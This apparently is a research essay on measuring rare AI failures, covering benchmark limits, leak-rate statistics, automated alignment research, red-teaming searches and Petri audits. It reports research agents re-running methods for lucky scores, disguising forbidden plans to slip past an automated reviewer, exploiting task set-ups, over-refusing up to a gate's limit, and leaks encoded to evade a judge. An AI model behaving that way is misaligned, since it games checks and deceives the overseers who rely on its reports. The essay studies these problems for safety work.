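Performance on benchmarks also differs from performance at work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart, where Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours, with data on real tasks inside AI companies. He estimates the 80% horizon on those tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR warns that most paid work is messier. METR also times people who are new to the task, so a task it counts as two hours might take an experienced employee much less time. Part of Naam's gap therefore comes from how METR measures task length. The rest reflects a difference between test and deployment, like the one in safety.

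### Slow tests of long tasks

In a 2026 forecast of the order in which AI will speed up areas of research, Jan Wehner expected most areas of capability research to come before most areas of safety research. Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, objected in the comments that task length would make capability research increasingly hard to speed up. Capability researchers try to get more capability for a given cost, so they usually need to measure capability. Once an agent does well on most tasks that take a week, the obvious test is to give it harder ones, and the results take a long time. Developers then have to either put a lot of effort into speeding up the test or find a quicker proxy for it.

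Shah thought that many areas of safety research could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours. A reader asked whether he only meant that safety researchers still had more easy discoveries to make. He replied that he was making a stronger claim, that safety researchers already rely on proxies, many of which can be run quickly, because they could never run the most direct test of alignment. That test would be to let an AI become powerful enough to take over and see what it does, which would also take a very long time.

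Wehner deferred to Shah on task length, but asked why capability tasks should be longer and whether the argument applied to every area of capability research. Shah allowed some exceptions. Research on cheaper training or inference (running a finished model) holds capability constant, so nobody has to measure it again, and pre-training already has a good proxy in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He came to think his point was more about the quality of feedback than the length of tasks. That bears directly on Wehner's argument, because better feedback was his main reason for expecting capability research to speed up first, and if Shah is right, that advantage shrinks as agents improve.

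Capabilities may already have become harder to measure. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, which should take a day. Restarts, repairs to tasks and human review of suspected cheating stretch this to a week or two. METR also considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks it was using in mid-2026. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* finds that human completion times are also getting harder to measure, and proposes tracking the combined cost of the human and AI work on a task as well. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, researchers are working on cheaper measures, such as AI judges that estimate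 a task's difficulty, but METR may still be unable to tell whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

The November update also includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Capability research involves designing evaluations, as safety research does, so capability researchers also face the problem of unclear criteria.

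Long tasks and rare failures slow research in different ways, however. Suppose a task takes a person a 40-hour week and an agent eight hours. A thousand runs then take 8,000 hours of agent time. The 3 million ten-minute runs needed to show that the leak rate is below one in a million take 500,000 hours, over sixty times as much. But a developer with enough machines could do all the ten-minute runs at once, whereas extra machines do not shorten an eight-hour run. In a loop like that of Chen and colleagues, long tests would mean fewer rounds of improvement a week. Rare failures would increase the agent time needed for each round, though short safety tests help to limit the increase.

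### Self-driving cars

Some capabilities are worth little until failures are very rare. A self-driving car that finished 99.9% of its trips without a crash would make an impressive demonstration, but a fleet making 100,000 trips a day would crash 100 times a day. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time-horizon method to self-driving, among other fields. A 50% horizon is an odd measure for driving, because a car that injured people at the American rate of 78 per 100 million miles would have an even chance of driving about 890,000 miles without injuring anyone, or about four years of non-stop driving at 25 miles an hour.

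Developers can establish part of this reliability on the road. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash rates per million miles alongside estimates for human drivers. A large fleet can gather meaningful evidence about injuries long before it drives the hundreds of millions of miles that RAND calculated would be needed for deaths. While a car still has a safety driver, the developer can also count how often that person takes over, since takeovers are more frequent than injuries. They are an imperfect proxy, because some prevent a crash and others are only precautions.

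Driving is therefore a clear exception to the idea that capability research needs only average scores, and so, probably, is any product that acts unsupervised where mistakes can injure people. But the requirement is less strict than many safety requirements. Human drivers provide a standard for comparison, which alignment lacks. A crash is usually obvious and harms a limited number of people, and a company can start in one city and withdraw if the results are bad, which it can't do if the first failure is a catastrophe.

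### Failures that users can tolerate

Most capability research can tolerate more errors than self-driving can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference code. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. These researchers value the agents highly even though the agents fail at most tasks that would take a person two to eight hours.

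Agents like these can be useful because a person or a test suite often catches the failure, and the agent can try again. If a method works 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.2% of the time. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest that retrying has a limit, since it always failed some tasks and more attempts would not solve them. Retrying still never makes the final result worse if someone can recognise a good answer. But it does harm when the failure is a leak, because three runs are about three times as likely as one to leak the password.

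Some capability failures are hard to see, though. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, an article on the same data, says that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. METR similarly found that agents did much worse when it assessed their work as a whole than when a program scored it. A subtle bug in a training pipeline could waste weeks of computing time. But such hidden mistakes seem common, so a reviewer who checks a few hundred pieces of work will find many.

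### Commercial demand for reliability

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* asks why models that could do roughly hour-long tasks half the time had not automated more hour-long work, such as writing emails. Reliability is probably part of the answer, since a customer who has to check every result saves less time. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to cut an agent's failure rate from one in five to one in a hundred, and then further. Some of the tools this requires would also help safety research, including judges that catch hidden mistakes, realistic simulated workplaces, and monitors that can stop a run. For example, the owner of a coding agent might pay for an output filter that blocks messages containing passwords, which a developer could improve by planting passwords in thousands of messages and counting how many the filter stops. These tools would also let agents complete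 longer tasks, so they would advance capabilities as well as safety.

Commercial demand for preventing failures is likely to fade as they become rarer. If a leak costs \$1 million in compensation and happens once per million runs, the expected cost is a dollar a run, which is worth reducing. At one leak per 100 million runs, the expected cost is a cent a run, and the owner might prefer to buy insurance. The owner's calculation leaves out harm to people who have no claim on the company, and damages larger than the company could pay.

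Visible accidents can also create demand for safety work. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that it grew significantly faster after the company responded to the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a model that behaves well only when there are signs that someone is watching might cause no visible accident for a long time, and would seem reliable to its customers.

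## What automated search does when the target is a rare failure

Suppose the owner of the coding agent assigns a team of automated researchers to stop it from leaking passwords. They use the loop from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, but with a new score. After each round of training, the evaluator runs the agent 1,000 times with a fake password in reach and counts the leaks. The method with the fewest leaks ranks first on the leaderboard.

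If the untrained agent leaks once in a million runs, nearly every method ties for first place. If 150 methods had no effect, all of them would have clean records six times out of seven. The rest of the time, one or two would drop to the bottom of the leaderboard by chance.

The search does only slightly better on a failure a thousand times as common. If the agent leaks once in 1,000 runs on average, a method that changes nothing has a 37% chance of showing no leaks in 1,000 test runs, so about 55 of 150 such methods pass. If a 151st method stops the leaks altogether, it ties with those 55. Because a method that stops the leaks always passes and one that changes nothing passes 37% of the time, passing raises the odds that a method works by a factor of only 2.7, from 1:150 to 1:55. A method that halves the leak rate is even harder to identify, because it passes only 61% of the time.

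When scores tie, the loop continues, and each researcher still needs a way to choose whose code to extend. Suppose they choose by the share of coding tasks completed. The search then optimises capability, and the leak test is only a pass-or-fail check. A method that leaks once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of passing, so the search could raise the leak rate a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the leaderboard would probably not show it. Such a rise is not guaranteed, but an agent that completes more tasks may do so partly by opening more files and running more commands, which gives it more chances to leak.

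The evaluator could recover the ranking by running each agent until it leaks and ranking the methods by how many runs they last. If agents leak about once every 1,000 runs, this takes about 150,000 runs for 150 methods. If they leak about once every million runs, it takes about 150 million, or \$150 million at a dollar a run. Even then the ranking is noisy, because a method that leaks half as often as another outlasts it only two times in three.

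### Fresh tests and reused tests

When the best of many methods is picked by its test score, that score also overstates how good the method is. If 150 methods all have a true score of 70%, the luckiest will score about 79% on a test of 200 questions. The 55 useless methods with clean records are another case of this selection effect.

For clean records the correction is mild, provided that every method gets fresh test runs. A method with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ runs with a probability of about $e^{-pn}$. Among $m$ methods, the chance that any with a rate of $p$ or more will pass is at most $m\,e^{-pn}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

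$$p \approx \frac{3+\ln m}{n}$$

on the failure rate of whichever clean method the search picks. For a single method this is the rule of three. For 150 methods the limit is about $8/n$, for 1,600 about $10.4/n$, and for a million only about $17/n$. The formula holds even if the researchers design each method in the light of all earlier results, because the new runs are still independent of the new method.

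The owner also doesn't have to test all 150 methods this thoroughly. They can let the search pick a winner in any way, then test only that one on 3 million fresh runs. Because the winner was chosen before those runs, seeing no leaks in them again gives a limit of $3/n$. If the winner leaks and the owner tests the runner-up, the number of finalists tested replaces $m$.

Reusing a test set can make an agent's leak rate look lower than it is. Suppose that 100,000 different wordings make the agent leak, and each turns up in one run in 10 million, for a total leak rate of 1%. A fixed set of 1,000 test runs will contain about ten of these wordings. If the researchers can see which runs leaked, they can train the agent to resist those ten, and it will no longer leak on the test set. By the rule of three, its leak rate would then appear to be below 0.3%. The true rate is still about 1%, since the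 other 99,990 wordings still work.

The damage is smaller if the evaluator reports less. Suppose every method is tested on the same runs and the researchers learn only whether it passed. After 150 rounds there are up to $2^{150}$ possible sequences of results, each of which could have led them to a different method. For that number, the formula gives a guaranteed limit of about $107/n$. If they instead learn the number of leaks in 1,000 runs, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which is uninformative. These limits hold even for the worst possible search, and an ordinary search will usually overfit much less.

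| How the owner tests | 95% upper limit after $n$ clean runs |
|---|---|
| One method, fresh runs | $3/n$ |
| 150 methods, fresh runs for each | $8/n$ |
| 150 methods, same runs, researchers told pass or fail | $107/n$ |
| 150 methods, same runs, researchers told which runs leaked | none |

### Training against the detector

Search also makes the judge's mistakes harder to correct for. Suppose again that the judge catches the 80% of leaks that are in plain text and misses the encoded ones. If an early version of the agent leaks once in 100 runs, the measured rate is 0.8%, and an owner who knows that the judge misses 20% of leaks can calculate the true rate of 1%.

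Now the developer trains the agent, penalising every run that the judge flags. The plain leaks may disappear while the encoded ones continue. The measured rate would then be zero, although the true rate would be one in 500. The owner's correction would no longer work, because zero divided by 0.8 is still zero. Training could also turn some plain leaks into encoded ones, since encoding a leak avoids the penalty too.

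Choosing among finished methods puts less pressure on the judge than training does. It can favour a method whose leaks happen to be encoded, but only if the 150 include one, whereas training can produce such an agent step by step. Hill-climbing is in between, because each researcher starts from code that has already scored well with the judge. A second judge that plays no part in training or selection stays informative, at least where it does not miss the same failures as the first.

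### Ten failures common enough to climb

The leaderboard could rank methods on the failures that Chen and colleagues chose. Their agents trained small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the winning methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

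Each of these winners is the best of up to 221 methods on benchmarks that the search reused throughout, so the percentages are somewhat too high. The agents saw only aggregate scores, never the test examples, which limits the overfitting. Tests outside the search, such as the held-out benchmarks, give better evidence of the gains. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods, picked the one that did best on the held-out benchmark, and tested it with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In a Petri audit, one model invents situations meant to provoke the failure, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Nobody had used these ratings to choose the methods, and they improved for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

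That generalisation depended on optimising for several benchmarks. When a team optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection (hiding instructions in data that the model processes), its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another, though it did well on a third. Three other teams each optimised for one jailbreak benchmark, training and scoring 453 methods between them. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change on the other benchmarks was within 0.03 of zero. More test examples from the same benchmark would not have revealed this, because the methods had improved on that benchmark's particular kind of prompt.

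Higher scores did not always mean better audit ratings, either. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The untrained model's audit rating for prompt injection was 8.7, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced it to 2.5 and the winner to 2.1. For deception, the middle method got 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the noise. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations: the benchmarks may provide no further useful signal, the small models may already be nearly as safe as they can get, or returns may diminish. They audited only four methods per failure, too few to distinguish between these explanations. Luck may also have inflated the top scores.

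The comparison with human researchers also needs caution. Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours on each idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. But the humans could not test or revise their ideas, and each failure had only one to seven human ideas to compare with the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. They also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. A shortage of ideas was evidently not the bottleneck in this study, which suggests that the loop's success depended a lot on scores that were informative and easy to obtain.

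### What slipped through the gates

The study also suggests that a capability can decline when a search checks it but does not reward it. Every method had to pass a capability gate, which rejected it only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a benchmark fell entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 prompts on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, a drop of up to 11 to 13 points could pass. Chen and colleagues report that IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the noise, but if the changes were independent and purely random, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. Chen and colleagues say that passing the gate rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

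In two longer experiments, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm at once, first in a model with 32 billion parameters and then in one with 72 billion. In both, a gate rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. In the smaller model's run, the highest-scoring submission scored 48 but failed the gate. The winner scored 21.6, and the lower end of its confidence interval for over-refusal was right at the gate's threshold. The larger model's winner cleared the threshold by 0.001. Refusing more is an easy way to look safer, so a search for safety tends to favor methods that over-refuse as much as the gate allows.

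With a rare failure, the roles would be reversed, since the search would optimize for capability and the gate would check for leaks. Carefully checking 200 prompts is enough to detect a ten-point drop in instruction-following, but not a rise in the leak rate from one in a million to one in 10,000.

### Re-running for a lucky score

Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating. Claude Sonnet 5 read the records of all 1,601 methods in pieces, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every record that looked suspicious. They confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent re-ran an unchanged method hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. In ten cases agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer (some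 cases belong to more than one group). Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

Re-running a method and keeping the best score gains only a few points on a benchmark of 200 examples, but it would badly distort a rare-failure score. A method that leaks on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of showing no leaks in a batch of 1,000, so an agent that submits it five times has a 90% chance of getting at least one clean batch. Pooling all the runs of the same method fixes this, because five batches of 1,000 would contain about five leaks.

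The 39 cases are the ones the monitor caught. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts to cheat, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that this might not be true of later models.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of the study, a strong model trained much weaker ones. Developers may soon need weaker models to train stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried over 50 data sets in about 60 hours. The best had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for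 the released Opus 4.8.

This result is impressive for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than the main experiments. The search targeted Petri audits, so they no longer served as an independent test, and the 65% is the best of dozens of attempts. The released model's training also had to cover much more than ten failures. The experiments did not test whether the improvement would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers usually build an agent's skills.

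### Why rare failures could not enter the study

Chen and colleagues paired a failure with a model only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark. On benchmarks where the score is the share of good answers, the model therefore had to fail more than one time in ten. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 independently graded examples, and the average was about 200. From the models that qualified, the researchers chose the one with the most room to improve.

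These rules are sensible for a loop that needs a score it can improve. Detecting a fall in a failure rate from 30% to 15% takes about 120 tests per version, which a typical benchmark in the study could supply, but detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430, more than most could supply. But the rules excluded rare failures from the start. Even a model with a perfect score on 200 examples could fail up to 1.5% of the time, or 15,000 times in a million runs.

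Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures first among the ways that automated alignment training could go wrong, and write that without benchmarks the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". Some failures lack benchmarks because they are new, and others because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. They also want estimates of very small risks that are accurate enough for agents to optimise against, and a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

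A method that fixes a common failure might also fix its rare forms. One of the best methods for reducing deception trained a model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement in them was true. The model learned to correct the false statement and accept the true one. If rare lies have the same cause as common ones, this should reduce both. Success on held-out tests and larger models makes that more plausible, but the methods from the single-benchmark experiments are a reason for caution, because they often failed to carry over even between common failures of the same type. The study didn't measure any rare failure before and after training, so it remains unknown whether these methods reduce rare failures too.

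### Weak teachers and single examples

An earlier experiment was even better suited to hill-climbing. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the data used to train a stronger one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

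Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%, at a cost of about \$18,000. The copies developed their methods on chat tasks. The best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding, and the second-best made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The trial tested a single idea with a simple scoring method, so it is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale. Anthropic concludes, however, that its agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they work with.

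Some agents exploited the set-up. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the strong model choose that answer without using the teacher. Another agent ran the program in a coding task where the model was supposed to judge whether the program was correct. Anthropic caught and disqualified both. Anthropic's measure of success is again an average, so a strong model that recovers 97% of the gap could still have learned some of its teacher's rare mistakes.

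*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) comes closer to addressing rare failures because its agent starts from a single example of bad behaviour. The agent guesses what provoked the behaviour, varies the guess step by step, and writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless queries for each variant. It then trains the model on a mixture of these queries and ordinary data, adjusting the mixture after each attempt. A developer who had seen one leak could use such an agent to generate hundreds of similar situations where leaks are common enough to count.

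Zhang and colleagues aimed for a failure rate below 5% on the generated queries, far above one in a million. Even that rate does not carry over reliably to other tests. In one sycophancy experiment, the trained model failed on 5.3% of the agent's own out-of-distribution queries, but it failed 42% of the time on an established sycophancy benchmark, down from 68% before training. The two tests do not measure exactly the same thing, but a gap that large suggests that the agent's variations on one example missed much of the behaviour. The approach also needs someone to find the first example, and a failure that happens once in a million runs may not appear until after release.

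### Errors that reviewers miss

The search discussed so far has a fixed test to pass. In a larger research programme, people also have to decide whether the tests measure the right thing and what to conclude from all the results together. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation could make these judgements less reliable.

Developers train research agents on human approval, and reviewers reject work in which they spot a mistake, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones reviewers tend to miss. Suppose 100 pieces of work contain ten obvious errors and one subtle error, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. On average, one obvious error and 0.8 of a subtle one get through, which raises the share of errors that are subtle from 9% to 44%.

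But the number of errors has also fallen from 11 to 1.8, so review has improved the work. Review does harm only if people treat approval as stronger evidence than it is, or if agents make more subtle errors than the people they replace. Bowkis and colleagues expect the latter for several reasons. Agents make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would let the model know it is being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and their arguments may eventually become too complex for people to follow.

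The rest of the argument concerns how people combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each supporting the claim that a new model is not scheming. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%, however many more papers share the assumption. This matters most for claims about very small risks, where even a slight chance of a shared mistake outweighs everything else.

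The August study offers some support for both parts. The agents' methods did end up only just passing the gates, where the checks were too coarse to stop them. Eight of the cheating cases were attempts to mislead the automated reviewer. The research was also highly correlated. 98% of the sycophancy methods used the same published technique, and 95% of the power-seeking methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Models from the same family also did much of the checking. Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the code monitor and the final reviewer of suspected cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge in the Petri audits of the small models. If these models share a blind spot, the checks could all miss the same problem.

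However, the held-out benchmarks could have exposed the winning methods as tricks, and they did not. This does not refute Bowkis and colleagues, who worry about tasks without clear criteria. Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. Bowkis and colleagues also present no new experiments, so we still have to rely on judgement to estimate how often automated research leads to overconfident assessments.

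Rare failures make this disagreement more pressing. A leak is easy to recognise, but if no test is large enough to contain one, someone has to infer the leak rate from other evidence, such as how the agent behaves on easier tests. Bowkis and colleagues distrust this kind of judgement. Later results would usually expose a mistaken inference, but too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

Suppose automated researchers produce a training method that passes every test but that nobody fully understands. To rely on it, the owner still needs an argument that passing those tests means leaks are rare enough, just as they would if a person had invented the method. If people do not trust agents to write or check that argument, they have to do it themselves, and automation has saved them only the work of finding the method. When the failure is rare, test results can provide only a small part of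 the argument, and the rest has to come from how the system works or how someone designed it.

Once the owner has such an argument, it might also hold for a simpler system. For example, if the argument rests on a separate program that keeps the password out of the agent's reach, the owner can prevent this leak by building that program, without the search.

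## Searching for failures instead of sampling for them

The owner of the coding agent does not have to wait for a leak to turn up by chance. A random test estimates an average over inputs, the failure rate $P_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1]$. Adversarial search means looking for inputs that make a model fail, and it aims at a maximum:

$$\max_{x \in S}\; P[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,].$$

Here $S$ is the set of inputs the searcher may try, and the only randomness left is in the model's choice of words. If $S$ contains one bug report that makes the agent leak half the time, the maximum is at least 50%, even if ordinary users would send that report only once in a billion runs.

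This objective suits automated research much better than a tiny average does. The owner could have AI agents write bug reports designed to extract a fake password, and rank their methods by how many different leaks each produces on the same budget, which gives the agents a score to improve. Automation can therefore help find leaks even where it cannot certify that none are left.

The count doesn't help before the first leak, though. If every bug report scores zero except the few that work, a searcher can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. It needs a score that starts to rise before a leak occurs, such as a judge's rating of how close the agent came to revealing the password, or some other hint about where to look.

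### One-sided evidence

If the search finds a leak and a person confirms it, that disproves the claim that no input in $S$ causes one. But one leak provides little evidence about the leak rate. A wording that took a million attempts to find might never occur in ordinary use, so the agent could still meet a limit of one in a million.

A search that finds nothing is only as informative as the searcher is strong. Suppose the owner thinks there is a probability $q$ that some input in $S$ causes a leak, and the searcher would find such an input with probability $s$ if there were one. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is

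$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s)+(1-q)}.$$

If the owner starts by thinking a leak is 50% likely, a report of no leaks from a searcher that would find an existing leak 90% of the time lowers that probability to 9%. The same report from a searcher that would find one 10% of the time lowers it only to 47%.

Researchers have often overestimated how well their methods find failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers quickly broke most published defences against adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model). Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain one way this happens in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. A model can become hard for a particular attack to break without becoming robust, and a developer who tests only with that attack will not notice. With stronger attacks,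 they reduced the accuracy of several recent defences to nearly zero.

A report that a search found no failures should therefore describe who did the searching. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that experts had spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, which guard a model against jailbreaks, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence about attackers with similar skills and time but weaker evidence about attackers with better tools, and it does not rule out jailbreaks that work only on particular questions.

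### Learning where to look from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) searched for failures in two kinds of simulated agent, one that drove a car around a track and one that kept a humanoid body standing. Each test run, or episode, either ended in a crash or a fall or did not, so they had no near misses to guide the search. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent's entire training took.

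They trained a network on records from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often, to predict how likely the agent was to fail from a given starting condition, such as the shape of the track or the position of the body. The searcher then drew many starting conditions at random and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. If the agent survived, the searcher drew a new batch. This saved time because the network took much less computation to run than the simulator.

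| Median agent | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time to first failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to first failure, guided search, with the network's training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The guided search could also distinguish between agents that would tie on a leaderboard. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents by random testing, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. With guided tests, corrected for the choice of starting conditions, they could identify the weaker agents and select one that was over three times as reliable.

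The method assumes that weak agents fail in ways related to how the final agent fails. In the simplest case, the chance of failure is a product $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ is how dangerous the situation $x$ is and $h$ is how failure-prone the agent $\theta$ is. The network can learn $g$ from agents that fail often, and errors in $h$ matter little. This probably works for leaks caused by carelessness, which early versions of a coding agent would share. It would work badly for a leak that requires a skill only the final version has, such as hiding the password in an innocent-looking file.

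A simpler search method in the same experiments started the agent from situations in which it had failed during training. This method usually found falls faster than random testing did. For one humanoid agent it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those situations, although it still fell in others.

### Searching over kinds of query

The driving and humanoid searches used only starting conditions that could arise in normal operation. With language models, a search can easily stray outside normal use. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, argue that fixed sets of test prompts are too small to catch rare failures, while programs that optimise a prompt find highly tuned wordings that users are unlikely to type. They therefore search for categories of query described in plain language, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query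 asks about family roles."

The search uses two small language models trained on 1.4 million publicly available user queries. One writes categories, and the other writes realistic queries that fit a given category. The target model answers 16 queries from the category, and a reward model rates how badly each answer violates a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The average rating is the category's score. Because the ratings are graded, a category that produces slightly bad answers scores higher than a harmless one, which helps guide the search toward categories that produce worse answers.

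One of the two search methods uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer to produce higher-scoring categories. The other keeps the five worst-scoring exchanges found so far and has Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe what their queries have in common. It then tries queries that match all or part of that description, along with some random ones, and repeats with the new worst five.

Rahn and colleagues compared both methods with random sampling of categories, giving each method 102,400 queries to the target model. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all 12 principles and three other models on three of the principles. Both methods did better than random sampling in every comparison. For the principle that the assistant should not threaten humanity or advocate AI supremacy, the highest-scoring category from random sampling scored 2.9 on Llama, while the two searches reached 11.7 and 10.9.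 These ratings have no natural unit, so they show that the searches found categories where the model behaves worse, but not how often it fails in them.

Many of the worst categories looked like deliberate attempts to get bad behaviour. To find more surprising ones, Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gives the lowest score to queries that openly ask for a violation. They ran filtered searches on seven models. In these searches, GPT-4.1-Mini often recommended improvised blades and lockpicks when a user asked for a list of prison survival items. Claude Opus 4.1, asked for ten business ideas in the grey market for cars, suggested staging accidents for insurance fraud. Claude Sonnet 4, asked for an essay on the Spring Festival, wrote as if it were remembering a childhood in China.

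These failures vary a lot in seriousness, and asking about prison tools is close to asking for contraband. But a category of inputs that cause failures is more useful to the coding agent's owner than a single unusual wording. If a certain kind of bug report appears in one run in 10,000, and the agent leaks in 5% of those runs, its overall leak rate is at least five in a million, which is enough to show that it exceeds the owner's limit. The owner would still need to know how common such reports are in real use.

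The search can miss failures that its reward model does not detect, or that depend on something its category writer would not describe. It also uses only the opening message of a conversation, but a coding agent may leak the password after fifty commands.

### Audits by a model that adapts

Petri, the auditing tool that provided an independent check in the August 2026 study, searches for failures over longer interactions. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher starts an audit by writing a seed instruction that describes a scenario and the behaviour to test for. An auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools that the target model can call. If the target refuses or does something unexpected, the auditor can change its approach or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. A judge then rates the transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception of the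 user and self-preservation.

Anthropic first applied Petri to 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, so each target produced 555 transcripts, each with five sets of ratings. The audits brought out deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with misuse. If 555 randomly sampled runs had shown no failures, the failure rate could still have been as high as about 0.5%. Petri can find failures more effectively than random sampling because the auditor tries to provoke them, but its scores are not failure rates. Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms because they depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, but says that comparisons between models are generally informative.

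Petri's ability to find failures depends on the auditor model and on the people who write the seeds. Anthropic found that models of the time were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations. The auditor also had recognisable habits. For example, its simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did. A target that detects such signs of a test may behave better than it would in deployment.

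Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to make the audits more realistic. Researchers rewrote the seeds and added a second model that asks the auditor to revise any move that seems implausible. Together, the changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested, though this measure misses any suspicion a model doesn't put into words. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more ordinary material. A developer who hadn't read the transcripts might have attributed the drop in drastic actions to safer models rather than to a weaker search.

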